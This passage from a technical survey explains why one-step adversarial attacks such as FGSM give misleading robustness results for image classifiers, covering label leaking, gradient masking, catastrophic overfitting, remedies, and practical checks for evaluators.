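Carlini and Wagner give no success rates for this test. FGSM already failed on more than half of the random targets on their ordinary MNIST network, so without a rate it is hard to judge how much of the failure is due to distillation.

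### Label leaking

Adversarial training on one-step examples makes one-step tests much less reliable. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found the first sign of this when they trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with adversarial versions, drew a random ε of up to 16 brightness levels for each, and tested the network on 50,000 validation images.

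A network trained on FGSM examples classified 76.6% of the unmodified images correctly. Under an FGSM attack with ε = 8 levels, its accuracy rose to 88.7%. Since the attack made the network more accurate, accuracy under this attack is clearly not a measure of robustness.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label and adds a simple, predictable pattern to the image, so a network can learn during training to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. When they trained and tested with a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label, stepping instead towards the class the network rated least likely, accuracy under attack was 73.4%, below the 77.3% on unmodified images. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable.

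They therefore advise against testing with any one-step attack that uses the true label, and suggest using the model's predicted label instead. This applies to the margin loss too, because the margin includes the true class's logit. A one-step Carlini-Wagner attack would then use the gap between the logits of the predicted class and the runner-up.

However, hiding the true label from the attack may not prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even when the attack did not use true labels, and treats it as a natural result of one-step training. On a network trained this way, the one-step attack lowered the loss instead of raising it over a range of small ε.

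The network trained on least-likely-class steps was not robust either. At ε = 8, its accuracy was 74.5% under one such step and 3.0% under ten smaller ones. An ordinary network scored 1.8% under the same ten-step attack, so the training improved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues explain this failure by showing that training can lower the network's loss on one-step examples in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no image within ε of the original has a high loss. Or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that the one-step attack produces harmless examples, even though other images within ε still have a high loss. The training loss is equally low in both cases, so minimizing it does not favor robustness.

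They attacked Kurakin's adversarially trained Inception v3 on 10,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16/256 to find out which had happened. Every attack in the table targets the least likely class.

| Attack | Gradients taken from the tested network | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0% |
| One step | 1 | 26.6% |
| One step computed on an undefended Inception v4 | 0 | 36.3% |
| Two steps | 2 | 58.3% |
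| Random move, then one step | 1 | 64.8% |

One step added less than 5 points to the network's ordinary error. A step computed on a different network, without access to the one under attack, did more damage. Moving the image at random before computing the gradient raised the error by another 38 points, more than an attack with two gradients did. On an ordinary Inception v3, the two-gradient attack was the strongest, with an error of 86.3%, compared with 80.0% for the random move and one step and 69.6% for one step alone. The gradient at the original image was therefore specifically misleading on the trained network. Label leaking cannot explain this, since none of these attacks used the true label.

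Training on one-step examples with a random start did not by itself make a network robust to multi-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples until it classified more than 90% of them correctly, but its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 18.0%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can set in abruptly during training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, which *SORA* (2026) defines as a sudden fall in accuracy under multi-step attacks to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. (An epoch is one pass over the training data.)

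Vivek and Babu followed the change in a wide residual network they trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples. After 4,000 training iterations, FGSM and PGD examples at 8/255 raised the loss by similar amounts. From about iteration 8,000, the network's logits on FGSM examples began to diverge from those on iterative examples. By iteration 60,000, PGD produced a far higher loss than FGSM. In a network they trained on PGD examples, the two losses stayed close throughout.

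The finished FGSM-trained network classified 94.04% of unmodified test images correctly and 98.54% of images attacked with FGSM. Its accuracy was 0.01% under 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and 0.02% with the margin loss, so either loss revealed the network's weakness once the attack took more than one step. The L2 attack also revealed it, finding adversarial examples at a mean distance of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for an ordinary network and 0.88 for the PGD-trained one.

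An evaluator who watches only FGSM accuracy during such a run would see the best results just after the defence had collapsed.

### Remedies up to 2026

Researchers have mostly tried to prevent the collapse without adding much computation to one-step training. *SORA* sorts their methods into randomisation (such as FBF's random start), adaptive step sizes, and regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss. Vivek and Babu used regularisation, penalising the difference between the logits for one-step and iterative adversarial versions of the same image. On MNIST, applying this penalty to just one image per batch raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 0.97% to 88.76%.

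*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an early warning of catastrophic overfitting. Before the overfitting begins, the attack's step lowers the loss on a few training images. The paper calls these abnormal adversarial examples and proposes penalising them, which adds negligible computation.

The best one-step methods now seem competitive with PGD training at 8/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm used for the FGSM step, which adds about 2% to the computation needed for FGSM training. Adding a noisy start and a penalty to this basic method gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 49.62% on CIFAR-10, within half a point of the best one-step methods in the same benchmark. PGD training reached 48.04% in the CARD tests, though the two networks may not be comparable.

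One-step training is harder at larger perturbation limits. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports severe label leaking and gradient masking with one-step training on ImageNet at 16 brightness levels, and similar problems on CIFAR-10 at 12 or 16. Its solution was to take two steps of 8 levels. The newer results at 8/255 do not show whether one step is now enough at those larger limits. The cause of these failures is also unsettled, and papers such as *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still offer new explanations.

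### Guided adversarial training and the margin loss

Guided adversarial training (GAT), the method in the earlier table, grew out of a margin attack. Sriramanan and colleagues first designed a multi-step attack that maximises the margin between probabilities plus an extra term:

λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖₂²

Here p(x) and p(x′) are the class probabilities for the original and changed images. The extra term rewards any change in these probabilities, and its gradient gives the most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already changed the most.

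For one-step training, they kept this term but replaced the margin with cross-entropy. They wanted to use the same loss for the attack and for training, and cross-entropy is better for training a classifier. GAT therefore does not train on one-step Carlini-Wagner attacks. Li and Yu's SEAT, described in the previous section, is closer because its attack uses the margin loss.

The extra term, like the squared distance in the L2 attack, has zero gradient at the original image, so it has no effect on a step taken from there. GAT therefore first moves every pixel up or down at random by a fixed amount, which makes the term's gradient nonzero, and then takes one sign step. In every other training iteration, it sets λ to 0 for the attack to vary the examples.

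GAT's AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 was 47.30%, about four points above FBF and nearly three above PGD training. On a larger network, GAT's accuracy rose to 50.27% while FBF's stayed at about 43%, which Sriramanan and colleagues attribute to catastrophic overfitting in FBF. They credit the gains partly to stronger one-step attacks. But the network also learns to keep the extra term small during training, which makes it respond smoothly around each image. The comparison in the table cannot separate this effect from that of the stronger attacks.

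### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

The results above support an asymmetric rule for reading one-step tests. The argument goes as follows:

1. A one-step attack produces one changed image at a known distance from the original.
2. If the model misclassifies that image, and the image is valid and within ε, then an adversarial example exists within ε.
3. If the model classifies it correctly, the attack has tested one point and left every other image within ε untested.
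4. Inferring robustness from a failure therefore requires a further premise, that the step would probably have succeeded if an adversarial example existed.
5. That premise is reasonable when the margin is nearly linear out to ε, but not when it bends sharply.
6. Training on one-step examples can make the margin bend sharply close to the training images.

The first three premises hold for any model, provided the evaluator checks the final, rounded image. Even a badly designed attack gives valid evidence when it succeeds, because the result doesn't depend on why the step worked. The fourth premise is open to dispute. A defender could argue that one-step attacks succeed on most images against ordinary networks, so surviving one must be some evidence of robustness.

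A failed attack is useful evidence that no adversarial example exists only if the attack works as well on the defended network as on an ordinary one. Suppose half the images have an adversarial example within ε. On the ordinary ResNet-18 in the earlier table, FGSM broke about 84% of images. If an attack finds 84% of the adversarial examples that exist, its failure on an image lowers the probability that the image has one from 50% to about 14%. On the FGSM-trained network, FGSM broke only about 3%, so a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 49%. An evaluator who has run only FGSM cannot know which case applies.

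This problem still arises in practice. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out security audits of medical prediction models. The audit gives each model a score out of 100, and 35% of the score comes from an FGSM test. Because these models have two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss give the same sign step, so the test is also a one-step Carlini-Wagner attack. The test computes the gradient on a logistic regression that stands in for the audited model, because some of the models are tree-based and have no usable gradient.

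Two tree-based models trained on FGSM examples got full marks on the FGSM test. Eniolade points out that the test cannot show whether the training worked or the substitute never found a damaging direction. The difference could affect whether a model is approved for use, which requires an overall score of at least 80 in the audit. One of the two models, a breast cancer classifier, scored 90.41, but it would have scored below 80 if its mark on the FGSM test had been below about 0.70 instead of 1.

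### Good uses for cheap attacks

One-step attacks are well suited to screening when the perturbation has a fixed size limit, because an image that one step fools needs no further testing. An evaluator can run a one-step attack on the whole test set and then run a slower attack only on the images that survive, much as AutoAttack does with its four stages. On the ordinary ResNet-18, only 16% of images survived FGSM. For a 10,000-image test set, screening would therefore take 10,000 gradient evaluations and a 1,000-step attack on the survivors about 1.6 million, compared with 10 million without screening. On the PGD-trained network the reduction is smaller, at about 45%. A minimum-norm attack still has to run on every image, because the one-step distance may be far larger than the minimum.

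Speed matters most in training. The MNIST training run that would take more than 300 days with the reference L2 attack needs only 5 minutes of one-step attacks at the same assumed speed. A one-step attack can be useful for training even if its measurements are unreliable, provided a stronger attack tests the finished network.

Developers can also use one-step attacks to track a model between versions. A sudden fall in accuracy under the attack usually means that something broke. A sudden rise is ambiguous, and on a network trained with one-step examples it may be the start of catastrophic overfitting.

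One-step attacks may also have an advantage when adversarial examples are transferred to another network. Kurakin and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one Inception v3 network and tried the successful ones on a second, trained from a different starting point. With ε = 16 levels, 56% of FGSM examples transferred, compared with 46% for an untargeted iterative attack and 13% for an iterative attack on the least likely class. These rates overstate FGSM's advantage because they include only successful examples, and FGSM had fewer of them. When all images were counted, FGSM caused errors on 52% and the untargeted iterative attack on 51%.

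### Checks that make one-step tests safer

Some warning signs are easy to check for. Accuracy under attack should never exceed accuracy on unmodified images, and checking this would have flagged both the 88.7% on ImageNet and the 98.54% on CIFAR-10. An evaluator can also plot accuracy against ε, as Carlini recommends in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*. Accuracy should fall as ε increases.

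Under a one-step attack, accuracy can rise with ε even when a network has no defence to mask its gradients. On Kurakin's ordinary network, accuracy under a least-likely-class step was 27.2% at ε = 8 and 29.5% at ε = 16. A longer step can overshoot a region where a shorter one succeeds. Counting an image as broken at ε if any smaller step broke it removes this effect and takes only a few forward passes.

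Taking a random step before the gradient step, or computing the gradient step on another network, tests whether the local gradient is misleading. Both tests revealed the ImageNet network's gradient masking, and each used one gradient per image.

The most valuable check is an iterative attack on a subset of the images. Running 100 steps of PGD on 100 images takes 10,000 gradient evaluations, the same as one step on 10,000 images. A sample of 100 is too small to distinguish similar defences, but it is enough to detect a network whose accuracy falls from 98% to zero. Repeating the check every epoch would show catastrophic overfitting soon after it begins. The margin loss is a sensible choice here because it avoids the zero gradients that cross-entropy can produce on very confident networks.

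The iterative attack needs checking as well. Carlini says iterative attacks should always do better than one-step attacks, since they can correct their direction along the way. If they do worse at the same ε, either the implementation is faulty or the gradients are misleading, as on the ImageNet network where a random move plus one step did better than two steps. Carlini also expects an iterative attack without a distance limit to reduce accuracy to 0%. A one-step attack can fail that test on an ordinary network, as FGSM did with most targets in 2016, because a longer step still follows the same direction. If the iterative attack fails either check, gradient-free attacks and random noise, both on Carlini's list, can be tried. If random noise makes the network misclassify images that the iterative attack could not, the reported robust accuracy is too high.
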